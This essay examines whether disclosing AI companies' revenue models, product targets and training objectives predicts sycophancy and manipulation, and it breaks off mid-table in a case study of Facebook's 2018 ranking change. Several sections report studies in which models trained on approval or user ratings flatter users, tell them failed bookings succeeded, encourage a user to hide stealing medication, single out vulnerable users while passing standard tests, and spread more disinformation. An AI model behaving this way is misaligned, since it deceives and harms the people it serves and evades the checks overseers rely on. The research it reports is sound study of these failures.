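# Disclosure of deployment incentives by AI companies, and whether it predicts sycophancy and manipulation

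## Revenue models, product targets and training objectives

A deployment incentive is anything that rewards a company for one behaviour of its released product over another. For an AI company, this covers how the product earns money, which metrics managers want to raise, and what training pushes the model towards. Incentive disclosure means telling users, researchers, regulators or the public about these incentives. AI companies publish far less about them than about what their models can do, which they describe in benchmark scores, safety reports and the technical summaries that accompany each release.

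The argument for disclosure is mostly that it could help outsiders foresee failures. Some failures of AI products seem to result from rewarding the wrong thing. The standard example is sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating users at the expense of accuracy or of their own interests. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it had made the assistant noticeably more sycophantic. The company explained only afterwards, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. An outsider who had known about the ratings beforehand might or might not have predicted the sycophancy.

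Much of the relevant information is still private. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (August 2025), by three former officials of US consumer-protection agencies, lists questions for AI companies. One is whether executives' pay depends on user growth, revenue per user or daily messages per user. Another is whether the company has run A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on random groups of users, to see if a sycophantic assistant keeps more users or sells more subscriptions.

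### From the business to the model

This section distinguishes three layers of incentive. The revenue model is how a product earns money, for example through subscriptions, advertising, usage fees or in-app purchases. A product target is a metric value that a team must reach or that managers use to judge it, such as a level of retention (the share of users who come back after a set time). The optimization objective is the quantity that a training process, ranking formula or launch decision actually pushes up.

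A hypothetical company sells an assistant for $20 a month and wants customers to renew. Renewal data arrives slowly, but its analysts notice that customers who skip a week often cancel, so management tells the product team to raise the share of users who return each week from 50% to 55%. The team decides that when two versions of the assistant both pass the safety tests, it will ship the one with the higher weekly return rate. If users return slightly more often to a version that praises their drafts and disputes fewer of their claims, the team ships that version, and at the next launch it ships a slightly warmer one. After a year, the assistant is much more agreeable than anyone at the company intended, even though no one wrote a memo asking for flattery.

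Every link in that chain is a proxy, a measurable quantity that the company uses in place of what it wants. Weekly return stands in for renewals, and renewals stand in for usefulness. Using these proxies isn't sinister. Jonathan Stray, who studies recommender systems (software that chooses and orders what a user sees, as in a social media feed), points out in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement* that ranking by engagement raises long-term retention, and that people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it.

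Still, a proxy can improve sharply while the product gets worse. Kohavi et al. (2012) describe a bug in an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, that gave people very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people who could not find what they wanted searched again and clicked on more ads. Companies that run many experiments therefore write down an "overall evaluation criterion", a launch score that combines several metrics. According to *Introduction and Motivation*, a textbook chapter on A/B testing, Bing's criterion weighs revenue against measures of user experience such as sessions per user, because using revenue alone would favour filling the site with ads.

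A company's revenue model, product targets and training objectives are only loosely related, so disclosing one is a poor substitute for disclosing another. Two subscription businesses can judge their teams by quite different metrics, and an advertising business and a subscription business can both try to get users to come back each week. The closest precedent for separate disclosure comes from social media. In *Better Feeds*, the Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI), a research centre at Georgetown University, argued that maximizing clicks and views suits platforms funded by advertising, and that these platforms reward product teams for short-term gains in usage. It asked platforms to publish separately the data and weights in their ranking systems, the metrics they use for long-term value to users, and the metrics by which they assess product teams.

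### How ratings become behaviour

OpenAI has described how it trains its assistant, and most large assistants go through a similar process. Engineers start with a base model, which has learned to predict what comes next in a huge body of text. They fine-tune it on examples of ideal responses, then apply reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. OpenAI writes that their relative weighting "shapes the behavior we get at the end of training".

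People cannot score millions of responses by hand, so companies train a reward model to imitate their judgement. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. In the commonest set-up, the Bradley-Terry model, each response gets a score $r$ such that the chance of a rater preferring response A to response B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, raters pick A about 73% of the time. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the person asking, those answers get higher scores.

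Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how such a lean affects a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure just described. In the idealized case, training multiplies the base model's probability of giving each response by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales the results to add up to one, where $r$ is the response's score and $\beta$ measures how hard the training pushes. On a prompt where the user believes something false, sycophancy then rises exactly when the agreeing responses have a higher average $e^{\beta r}$ than the correcting ones. For gentle training, this means comparing average scores. Hard training is less predictable, because a few agreeing responses with extremely high scores can increase sycophancy even if the correcting responses score higher on average. Where the base model almost always gives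 the same kind of answer regardless of the user's opinion, there is little for training to amplify.

They also checked how often real reward models meet the condition. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief or a challenge to a previous answer, generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. They then had a model write several candidate answers and kept the one with the top score, a simple way to optimize harder for reward. Generating more candidates increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreeing responses had scored higher and reduced it on the rest.

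That is good evidence that a training objective helps predict sycophancy. Making the prediction requires access to the reward model, though, and companies rarely publish the ones behind their commercial assistants. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that the tilt is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since people tend to favour what they already believe. A thumbs-up button collects ratings in this way. If the conjecture is right, it would be useful to know who rates the answers as well as how much the ratings count.

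After training, OpenAI runs offline tests, safety evaluations and hands-on sessions with experienced staff. It then runs an A/B test on a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The launch decision is also a round of optimization, so a company could remove user approval from its training reward and still select for approval when it decides what to ship.

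### A proxy that fails, in numbers

Suppose an assistant can answer requests for personal advice in an agreeable style or a candid one, with these invented scores out of ten:

| Answer style | Immediate approval | Long-term benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 9 | 3 |
| Candid | 6 | 8 |

Let the reward be $w \times \text{approval} + (1-w) \times \text{benefit}$, where $w$ is the weight on approval. The agreeable style scores $3 + 6w$ and the candid style scores $8 - 2w$, so the agreeable style scores higher once $w$ exceeds 0.625. The candid style leads by 7.0 to 6.0 at $w = 0.5$ and by 6.8 to 6.6 at $w = 0.6$, while the agreeable style leads by 7.2 to 6.6 at $w = 0.7$.

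A small change in the weight can cause a large change in behaviour. If the base model uses each style half the time and $\beta$ is 5, the formula above gives agreeable answers 27% of the time at a weight of 0.6 and 95% of the time at 0.7.

Publishing the weight would have given only a partial warning, because the weight at which the agreeable style wins depends on the gaps between the styles' scores. Here the agreeable style leads by 3 points on approval and trails by 5 on benefit. If it led by only 1 point on approval, the weight would have to exceed 0.83 for it to win. Someone who saw the published weight of 0.7 would therefore also need to know how much users enjoy agreement. The example also favors the company by assuming that somebody can measure long-term benefit. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper that calls for assistants optimized for users' well-being,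 note that such benefits arrive late and are hard to observe at scale, so training falls back on dense proxies like engagement and perceived helpfulness. In practice, the right-hand column, for benefit, usually holds another set of ratings.

Meta has tested something close to the whole chain on a live product. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the "Love" reaction, a heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply, as a training signal. About 0.1% of replies get one. They chose it partly because it tracks retention. When the share of a new user's first-day replies with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same increase in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds. They trained a reward model to predict hearts and added it to the rewards for helpfulness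 (weight 0.7) and safety (0.3), with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They then tested the three versions on real users.

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the lower weight and 28% with the higher one, while helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16% respectively. Replies became more "positive and bubbly", and the biggest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The most heavily optimized version also began to say goodbye for no reason, in one case turn after turn, because people often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation and the reward model had learned to associate farewells with hearts.

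The two optimized versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and tended to end conversations. Someone who knew only that Meta wanted retention would probably have predicted an assistant that prolongs conversations with more questions and hooks. To predict the actual behavior, an outsider would have needed to know the exact training signal and what kind of message tends to earn it. The cheerfulness was easier to guess from the revenue model, the product target or the training objective alone.

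### Sycophancy, manipulation and ordinary helpfulness

In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose three conditions that must all be met for a response to count as sycophantic, so a bubblier tone alone is not enough. The user must give a cue, such as a belief, a preference or a view of themselves, and the response must shift towards it. The shift must also damage what the paper calls epistemic integrity, for instance by leaving a false premise standing, dropping a needed caveat or expressing more confidence than the evidence allows.

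Suppose a man writes that he feels fine and has decided to stop taking his blood pressure tablets. A reply that congratulates him on listening to his body meets all three conditions. A reply that sympathizes with his being tired of tablets, then explains that he may feel fine because of them and should see his doctor before stopping, is warm and not sycophantic. Agreeing with someone who is right, or changing an answer because of new evidence, is not sycophantic either. Sycophancy need not involve a factual error. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, study a social form, in which the assistant endorses the user's conduct or self-image and there may be no fact to get wrong.

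Manipulation is influence that exploits emotion, habit or ignorance in ways people would reject if they saw them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, contrasts it with rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons and succeeds only if they survive the listener's scrutiny. On this account, manipulation always does harm as a process, because it bypasses a person's judgement, and it may also do harm through its outcome. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The difference matters in practice because the frequency of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds in the study's experiments with 10,101 participants, so a forecast of manipulative behaviour is not also a forecast of the harm it causes.

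Sycophancy typically makes people more confident in what they already believe, while manipulation changes what they believe or do to suit the manipulator. The two can overlap, as when flattery keeps a lonely user from logging off. Ordinary helpfulness differs from both because the user could read a full account of how the answer was produced and still be glad of it.

An AI system can have an incentive to manipulate users even if no one at the company intends it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) says that a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises its reward during training. A recommender rewarded for watch time, for example, has an incentive to lead people into a long video series that they finish only because they have already spent hours on it. A system that optimizes over many steps has more opportunity to build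 habits in users than one that optimizes a single reply. The paper also notes that an incentive does not guarantee the behaviour, since the system may lack the data, training or capacity to act on it. The behaviour can also occur without the incentive, when a model imitates manipulative text in its training data.

### Who learns what, and when

Companies volunteer some information about incentives, as Meta did with the Love experiment and OpenAI with its description of training, but they choose what to disclose and often do so after the event. Laws and courts compel them to disclose more. Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language, but its wording leaves room for interpretation. KGI's *Better Feeds EU Policy Brief 2025* reports that the first audits under the Act revealed significant variation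 in how platforms interpret the definitions. Employees leak the rest. Leaks can be franker than anything a company would approve, but they are fragmentary and unpredictable.

The disclosure needed also depends on the audience. Users can act on a plain sentence, and Anderson and colleagues want providers to state whether each mode of an assistant aims at engagement, immediate satisfaction or longer-term outcomes. Researchers need the weights, the exact definitions of the metrics and ideally the reward model itself to run a test like that of Shapira and colleagues. Regulators can demand confidential material that no company would publish, such as experiment results and bonus plans. Investors already get figures for revenue and user growth, which describe the revenue model well but give almost no information about the training reward.

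### What "predicts" has to mean

The claim that disclosed incentives predict failures is stronger than the claim that they explain them. Once a product has flattered its users, almost any revenue model can be used to explain why, since subscriptions depend on renewals, advertising on attention, and usage fees on long conversations. Disclosed incentives predict a failure only if the information was available to someone outside the company beforehand and was specific about the kind of failure. Knowing that a company wants people to use its product is not specific enough, because that incentive is equally consistent with flattery, nagging notifications and good quality.

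The information must also separate the products that failed from those that did not, which is where most of the difficulty lies. Suppose four of ten assistants turn out to be badly sycophantic. If nine of the ten disclose a retention target, including all four failures, an assistant with such a target has a 44% chance of being a failure, against 40% for one picked at random, so the disclosure is true but nearly useless for prediction. Suppose instead that four of the ten disclose a heavy weight on user approval, and three of those four fail. The chance of failure is then 75% with the heavy weight and 17% without it, and a regulator with time to inspect only four products can use the disclosure to choose them.

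### Early warning or old news

On one view, incentives shape products, so knowing a company's incentives should help predict how its products will behave. Much of the evidence for this view comes from experiments by Cheng and colleagues. Across two studies with 1,604 participants, people rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use the sycophantic model again, even though its answers made them less willing to repair a conflict. If sycophancy raises both approval and return visits, then training on approval or basing launch decisions on return visits is a fair sign that a company's product will become sycophantic.

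On the opposing view the incentives are obvious, every firm shares them, and publishing them adds little. Many users have already drawn the conclusion for themselves: *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports a widespread belief among them that companies make assistants agreeable on purpose, to keep people engaged. The Integrity Institute, an association of people who have worked on safety problems inside social media companies, makes a related admission in *Ranking and Design Transparency* (2021). In feeds that rank by engagement, it says, the most important inputs are "trivial", such as how engaging a post is overall. (The same slides nevertheless ask platforms to publish their top-line objectives and how they compute the final score.)

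Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 60 standard messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. This counts against the view that commercial pressure steadily makes models more sycophantic. In their experiment with 1,500 participants, people found a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic than usual less useful and less enjoyable, and were somewhat less willing to use it again.

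This result is probably compatible with that of Cheng and colleagues, although the two seem to conflict. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering model with an unflattering one, on personal conflicts. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a model that was already fairly flattering with a very flattering one, on decisions such as how to invest or how much to give away. Both results hold if people like some validation but tire of more. In that case, a retention target would encourage moderate flattery but no more than that, and an outsider who knew about the target would correctly predict that it increases flattery but misjudge by how much.

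*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) raises a harder problem for the early-warning view. In its mathematical model, a company wants its assistant to look as reliable as advertised, and users do not know how reliable it is on their topic. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones, the company's best policy is to shade some answers towards what users already believe. The model includes no reward for agreement, so inspecting the training objective for one would not reveal this incentive to shade answers. This result is theoretical, and nobody has shown that any company behaves this way, but every company has the motive it assumes.

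Part of the disagreement arises because some people mean revenue models and others mean product targets or training objectives. The sceptics have a strong case on revenue models, which anyone can read off a pricing page. Their case is weaker on the weight given to a thumbs-up signal, or the metric that decides a launch, because outsiders mostly cannot tell whether companies differ on these.

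## Experiments that change what a model is rewarded for

Outsiders seldom know the exact objective a commercial assistant was trained on, so they can only guess why it fails. Researchers can avoid this problem by setting the objective themselves. For example, they train one copy of a model to earn good ratings or to sell products, and compare it with a copy without that training. These experiments change little else, so if knowing the objective helps predict failures anywhere, it should help here.

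### What human raters reward

Most assistants learn partly from people's choices between pairs of answers. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether raters favoured agreement in 15,000 such choices from hh-rlhf, a public dataset Anthropic collected to train helpful assistants. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and fit with the user's views, and a regression estimated how much each feature influenced the raters. Other things being equal, raters favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs, and this was consistently one of the best predictors of their choices. The preference was mild, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

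The same researchers examined the preference model (or reward model) behind Claude 2, which Anthropic released in 2023. They assembled 266 misconceptions and used the model to score several replies to each. A reply that endorsed the misconception outscored a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually outscored the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. These endorsements were unusually persuasive because the researchers had generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the best.

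Optimizing against this preference model had mixed effects. Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes as it went through reinforcement learning. But when the researchers sampled several answers from an earlier model and kept the one with the top score, that model became less likely to repeat users' mistakes as the number of answers rose to 32. Claude 2 was also somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so human ratings can't be the whole explanation.

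Data of this kind is hard to interpret because agreeing with the user is often correct. The Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counted agreement as a failure only where the user's claim called for correction, qualification or resistance. An AI grader scored how agreeable the answers were in three preference datasets: hh-rlhf, Chatbot Arena (a public site where users vote between two models' answers) and Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

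| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In hh-rlhf, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues used, raters favoured agreement mostly when the user was right. This doesn't overturn the earlier result, since the regression already took truthfulness into account, but it suggests that much of the raters' preference for agreement is harmless. More worryingly, Chatbot Arena voters strongly preferred responses that validated people who were wrong about a moral or personal matter, while Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred the opposite.

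A company could truthfully describe any of these datasets as "human preference data", and an outsider would learn almost nothing from that phrase about which behaviour the data would encourage. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on the three datasets, so how much their differences would affect a model's behaviour is still a guess.

### Training on users' own ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a model trains on users' ratings of their own conversations. Unlike paid raters, who mostly have no stake in the conversations they judge, these users may badly want a particular answer or be unable to see what the assistant did.

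They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. Some users described a problem such as gambling or drug use and wanted encouragement. Others asked for a booking that the software then failed to make, asked whether to try something risky, or asked about politics. Training went as follows:

1. The model talks with a batch of simulated users.
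2. The simulator rates each of the model's replies from 1 to 10, as the user would.
3. The researchers treat the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down examples, and discard the rest.
4. A training method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which works with separate good and bad examples instead of matched pairs, makes replies like the good ones more likely and replies like the bad ones less likely.
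5. The updated model talks with a new batch of users, and the cycle repeats until ratings stop rising.

The procedure includes no instruction to deceive, but users in the booking setting could not see the error message. They tended to give lower ratings to replies that mentioned the error than to replies that hid it, so the good examples increasingly consisted of replies that hid it. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, and the trained model told users that failed bookings had succeeded. In the counselling setting, the model learned to encourage whatever the user wanted to do. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a lottery habit, was thinking of selling medication from work to pay for tickets. The model called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice.

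Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful after this training, and a variant of Expert Iteration, a different training method, gave similar results. The ratings therefore seem to be the cause, rather than something specific to one model or algorithm.

### How an average hides harm to a few

Most people with a gambling problem probably don't want a chatbot to encourage their gambling. Williams and colleagues therefore reran the counselling setting with only 2% of users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could get good ratings from them. The model learned to behave badly towards those users and appropriately towards nearly everyone else.

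Some invented ratings show why training leads there:

| The model's behaviour | Rating from the 98% | Rating from the 2% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid with everyone | 7 | 4 | 6.94 |
| Harmful to everyone | 2 | 9 | 2.14 |
| Harmful only to the 2% | 7 | 9 | 7.04 |

Targeting earns the highest average, so optimization favours it. The improvement over candour is only a tenth of a point, which a manager looking at a dashboard would take for modest progress. The third step of the procedure can also give the minority more influence than its size suggests. In a batch of 1,600 conversations, 2% is 32 people, and the top sixteenth is 100 conversations. If all 32 received harmful replies and gave them top marks, they would supply almost a third of the good examples.

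The simulated users came with background notes, similar to what a chatbot's memory feature might store, which the model could use to identify people to target. The notes on gameable users implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The researchers worried that this hint was too strong, so they replaced it with an arbitrary one, in which gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target people who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes implied gullibility. When both kinds of user started with identical messages, so that the model could distinguish them only by the rest of the conversation, it was harmful in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

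Standard tests did not detect this behaviour. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original on the sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues and on a common toxicity test, presumably because the test questions contained none of the cues that set off the harmful behaviour. The researchers also tried two safeguards, which helped only partly. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved test scores but did little to reduce the harm. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training stopped the lies in the booking setting, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by bringing up the weather at their destination.

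A company with such a model could publish an average satisfaction score and benchmark results that were accurate and reassuring. An outside tester who knew that the model had been trained on end users' ratings, with access to their profiles, would at least have a reason to test it with profiles of vulnerable users.

### Sales, votes and engagement

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied competition for an audience rather than individual ratings. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each task, the models trained on 1,024 real product descriptions, biographies or articles and were tested on 1,024 new ones. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 characters, who compared two messages at a time and picked a favourite. One version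 of the training taught each model to reproduce the winning message, and the other also taught it to predict the audience's stated reasons.

GPT-4o then checked the messages for false or harmful content. Each row of the table below shows a model's gain from training with reasons and the change in deception from the same run. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement on the original model.

| Task and model | Win rate against original | Type of deception | Before | After |
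|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour also increased in both models. Nine of the ten combinations of model and harm got worse, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The exception was Llama on social media, which won more often while spreading less disinformation.

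The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look tidier than it was by pairing some gains and harms from different training runs. It sets a 6.3% increase in sales beside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7% in the run with the 6.3-point sales gain. The election figures pair one model's gain in votes with the other model's rise in disinformation and populism. The largest figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, does come from the same run as the 7.5-point gain beside it. In that run, about 49 posts in 1,024 contained disinformation, up from 17.

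The increase in persuasiveness carried over to people, at least for sales. Human participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitch to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, close to the simulated result. A much larger study of political persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models in three experiments with 76,977 participants. It compared several ways of making models more persuasive and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Additional training increased persuasiveness by as much as 51% and prompting by as much as 27%. Where these methods made the models more persuasive, they also systematically made them less accurate.

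The rule of thumb that optimizing for persuasion somewhat reduces accuracy therefore has decent support, including evidence from real audiences. It can't be used to estimate how much accuracy a given product will lose, and for Llama's social media posts the effect went in the opposite direction.

### Objectives that sound harmless

Companies are more likely to describe an assistant as warm or supportive than as persuasive. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested training for warmth on five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o. They took 3,667 replies from real chatbot conversations, had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style with the same factual content, and trained each model to imitate the rewrites. The training used no reward, so the choice of examples set the objective.

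The warm models had higher error rates than the originals on all four sets of test questions, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase, estimated by regression, was 7.4 points. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes the worst combinations of model and question.) The gap widened to 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief and to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, which lost 8.6 points on a test of broad knowledge. All five refused harmful requests about as often as before, so a company that ran only those tests would have found little wrong.

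The best part of the design is its control, in which the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, blunt style. Compared with the originals, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher to 13 lower. Warmth therefore probably caused the warm models' higher error rates, since training on new examples does not explain them by itself. Instructing models to be warm, without training them, had a weaker and less consistent effect. However, Ibrahim and colleagues counted validating language as part of warmth, so the training objective was itself rather close to sycophancy. A company that trained for a narrower kind of warmth might get better results.

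AI judges often score replies in place of human raters, and how a company spells out such a value then matters a great deal. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring instructions, or rubrics, for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views", and the one for social harmony favoured replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

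The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B using rubrics for 20 values, and using a second set that prioritized the opposite of each value. After 1,000 steps, models trained for the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained for the opposites and 37.9% for models trained with a neutral judge. All 20 values produced more inappropriate agreement than their opposites, and the average gap grew from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to nearly 3 at the end. But the researchers had searched for values likely to have this effect. When they picked 20 values at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it.

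A reader of the social harmony rubric could quickly have predicted trouble. The words "social harmony" in a list of company values would have been much weaker evidence of it.

### From the laboratory to products

The most obvious objection to these experiments is that the users in several of them were simulated. Williams and colleagues wrote prompts that made their simulated users reward bad behaviour, and the booking software in their experiments always failed. They answer that a small minority of such users would be enough to produce the behaviour. That seems right, but nobody knows what share of real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to drink, or whether a company's other training would outweigh the effect of their ratings.

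Meta's live experiment with "Love" reactions partly answers the objection, because its users were real. As the first section described, optimizing for hearts made replies bubblier and less helpful. Safety scores also fell. Han and colleagues traced part of the conflict with safety to the reward model, which sometimes penalized appropriate refusals because people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that refuses a request. The team tried filtering such examples out of the training data, but this helped only marginally. Chai, a maker of companion chatbots, has also trained on engagement from real users.

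A second objection is that the experiments used simpler objectives than commercial products do. Williams and colleagues used simulated ratings as the only reward in their main experiments, and El and Zou rewarded only winning, whereas a company would normally reward accuracy and safety too. Meta gave helpfulness and safety more total weight than hearts, and both still declined. Mixed objectives probably shrink these effects without removing them, so the laboratory results are better evidence of the direction of a failure than of its size.

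Some of the effects may also come from something other than the stated objective. El and Zou mainly compare trained models with untrained ones, which can't separate the effect of training for sales from the effect of fine-tuning itself. When Qwen was trained only on winning sales pitches, its win rate barely changed, at 50.1%, but misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. That increase is hard to attribute to success at selling. The other two studies use cold models and reversed rubrics to rule out fine-tuning itself as the explanation, so their smaller effects are arguably better evidence.

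The main difficulty in predicting behavior from a training objective is how much depends on other details. Three datasets of human preferences differed in whether they rewarded validating people who were in the wrong, and the same engagement objective increased disinformation in one model and reduced it in another. Sycophancy can also increase without any further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 finished models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the user's question. Inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect. The profiles were synthetic and the questions were designed to invite sycophancy, so these figures aren't estimates for ordinary use. Even so, a company could publish every detail of its training and still not disclose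 a memory feature that makes its assistant agree too much.

### Which incentives to disclose

This evidence supports disclosing the optimization objective in considerable detail. It does not directly support disclosing revenue models or product targets, because none of the experiments varied them. El and Zou's sales task comes closest, but it rewarded individual sales pitches rather than a company's earnings.

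The disclosure "We train on user feedback" is too vague to be very useful. A better one would give the source and weight of the ratings, whether the model can see information about the people who give them, and what behavior an AI judge's rubrics reward. For preference data, it would also help to know how often the raters rewarded agreement with people who were wrong.

Access to the reward model itself would be even more useful. Han and colleagues used one to score ten versions of Meta's chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, and the average scores correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in hearts when users tried each version. Meta could therefore predict before a release whether people would send more hearts, although the team warns that slow signals such as retention are much harder to model. An outside auditor with the same access could take a few hundred pairs of replies, one endorsing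 a user's harmful plan and one questioning it, attach profiles of lonely or gullible users, and see which reply scores higher. This would not require the company to publish the reward model or the auditor to wait for the product to fail.

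## Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed, the list of posts people see when they open Facebook, would favour "meaningful social interactions". The company kept the ranking formula and its own research on the effects private until 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked a large collection of internal documents. This is one of the few cases in which outsiders eventually saw most of the incentives behind a commercial product. Researchers can therefore ask how useful each piece of information would have been to an outsider at the time.

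### The goal Facebook announced

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote that he was changing his product teams' goal from "helping you find relevant content" to helping people have more meaningful social interactions (quoted in Lincoln Daily News, *Facebook to emphasize friends, not news*). This was an unusually direct disclosure of a product target. Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice, predicting that time spent on Facebook and some measures of engagement would fall.

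Facebook was also worried about falling engagement, a motive it publicized less. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reported from the leaked documents that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that staff feared users might eventually leave altogether. An outsider could have guessed this motive. Facebook made nearly all its money from advertising, and *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) points out that the company's financial filings had for years warned investors that lower engagement could hurt revenue.

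### Thirty points for a comment

Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes an internal note from December 2017 in which Facebook staff explained how, in little over a month, they had chosen the weights for the company's metric of "meaningful" interaction. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also used experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments to predict how many more posts people would write. The metric therefore partly measured what kept people posting, which is not quite what most readers of the announcement would have understood by "meaningful".

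These were the main weights for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment generally counted as significant if it had at least five different words or so. Facebook could then multiply the points according to how close the two people were, by 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. (Metz gives 15 points for replying to an event invitation, while Hagey and Horwitz give 5 or 30 depending on the reply.)

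Suppose one person posts a photo of a new puppy and another posts an angry complaint about a plan to close a local road. With invented numbers of interactions, they score as follows:

| Interaction | Puppy: count | Puppy: points | Road: count | Road: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 200 | 200 | 30 | 30 |
| "Love" reactions | 10 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| "Angry" reactions | 0 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Reshares without text | 0 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
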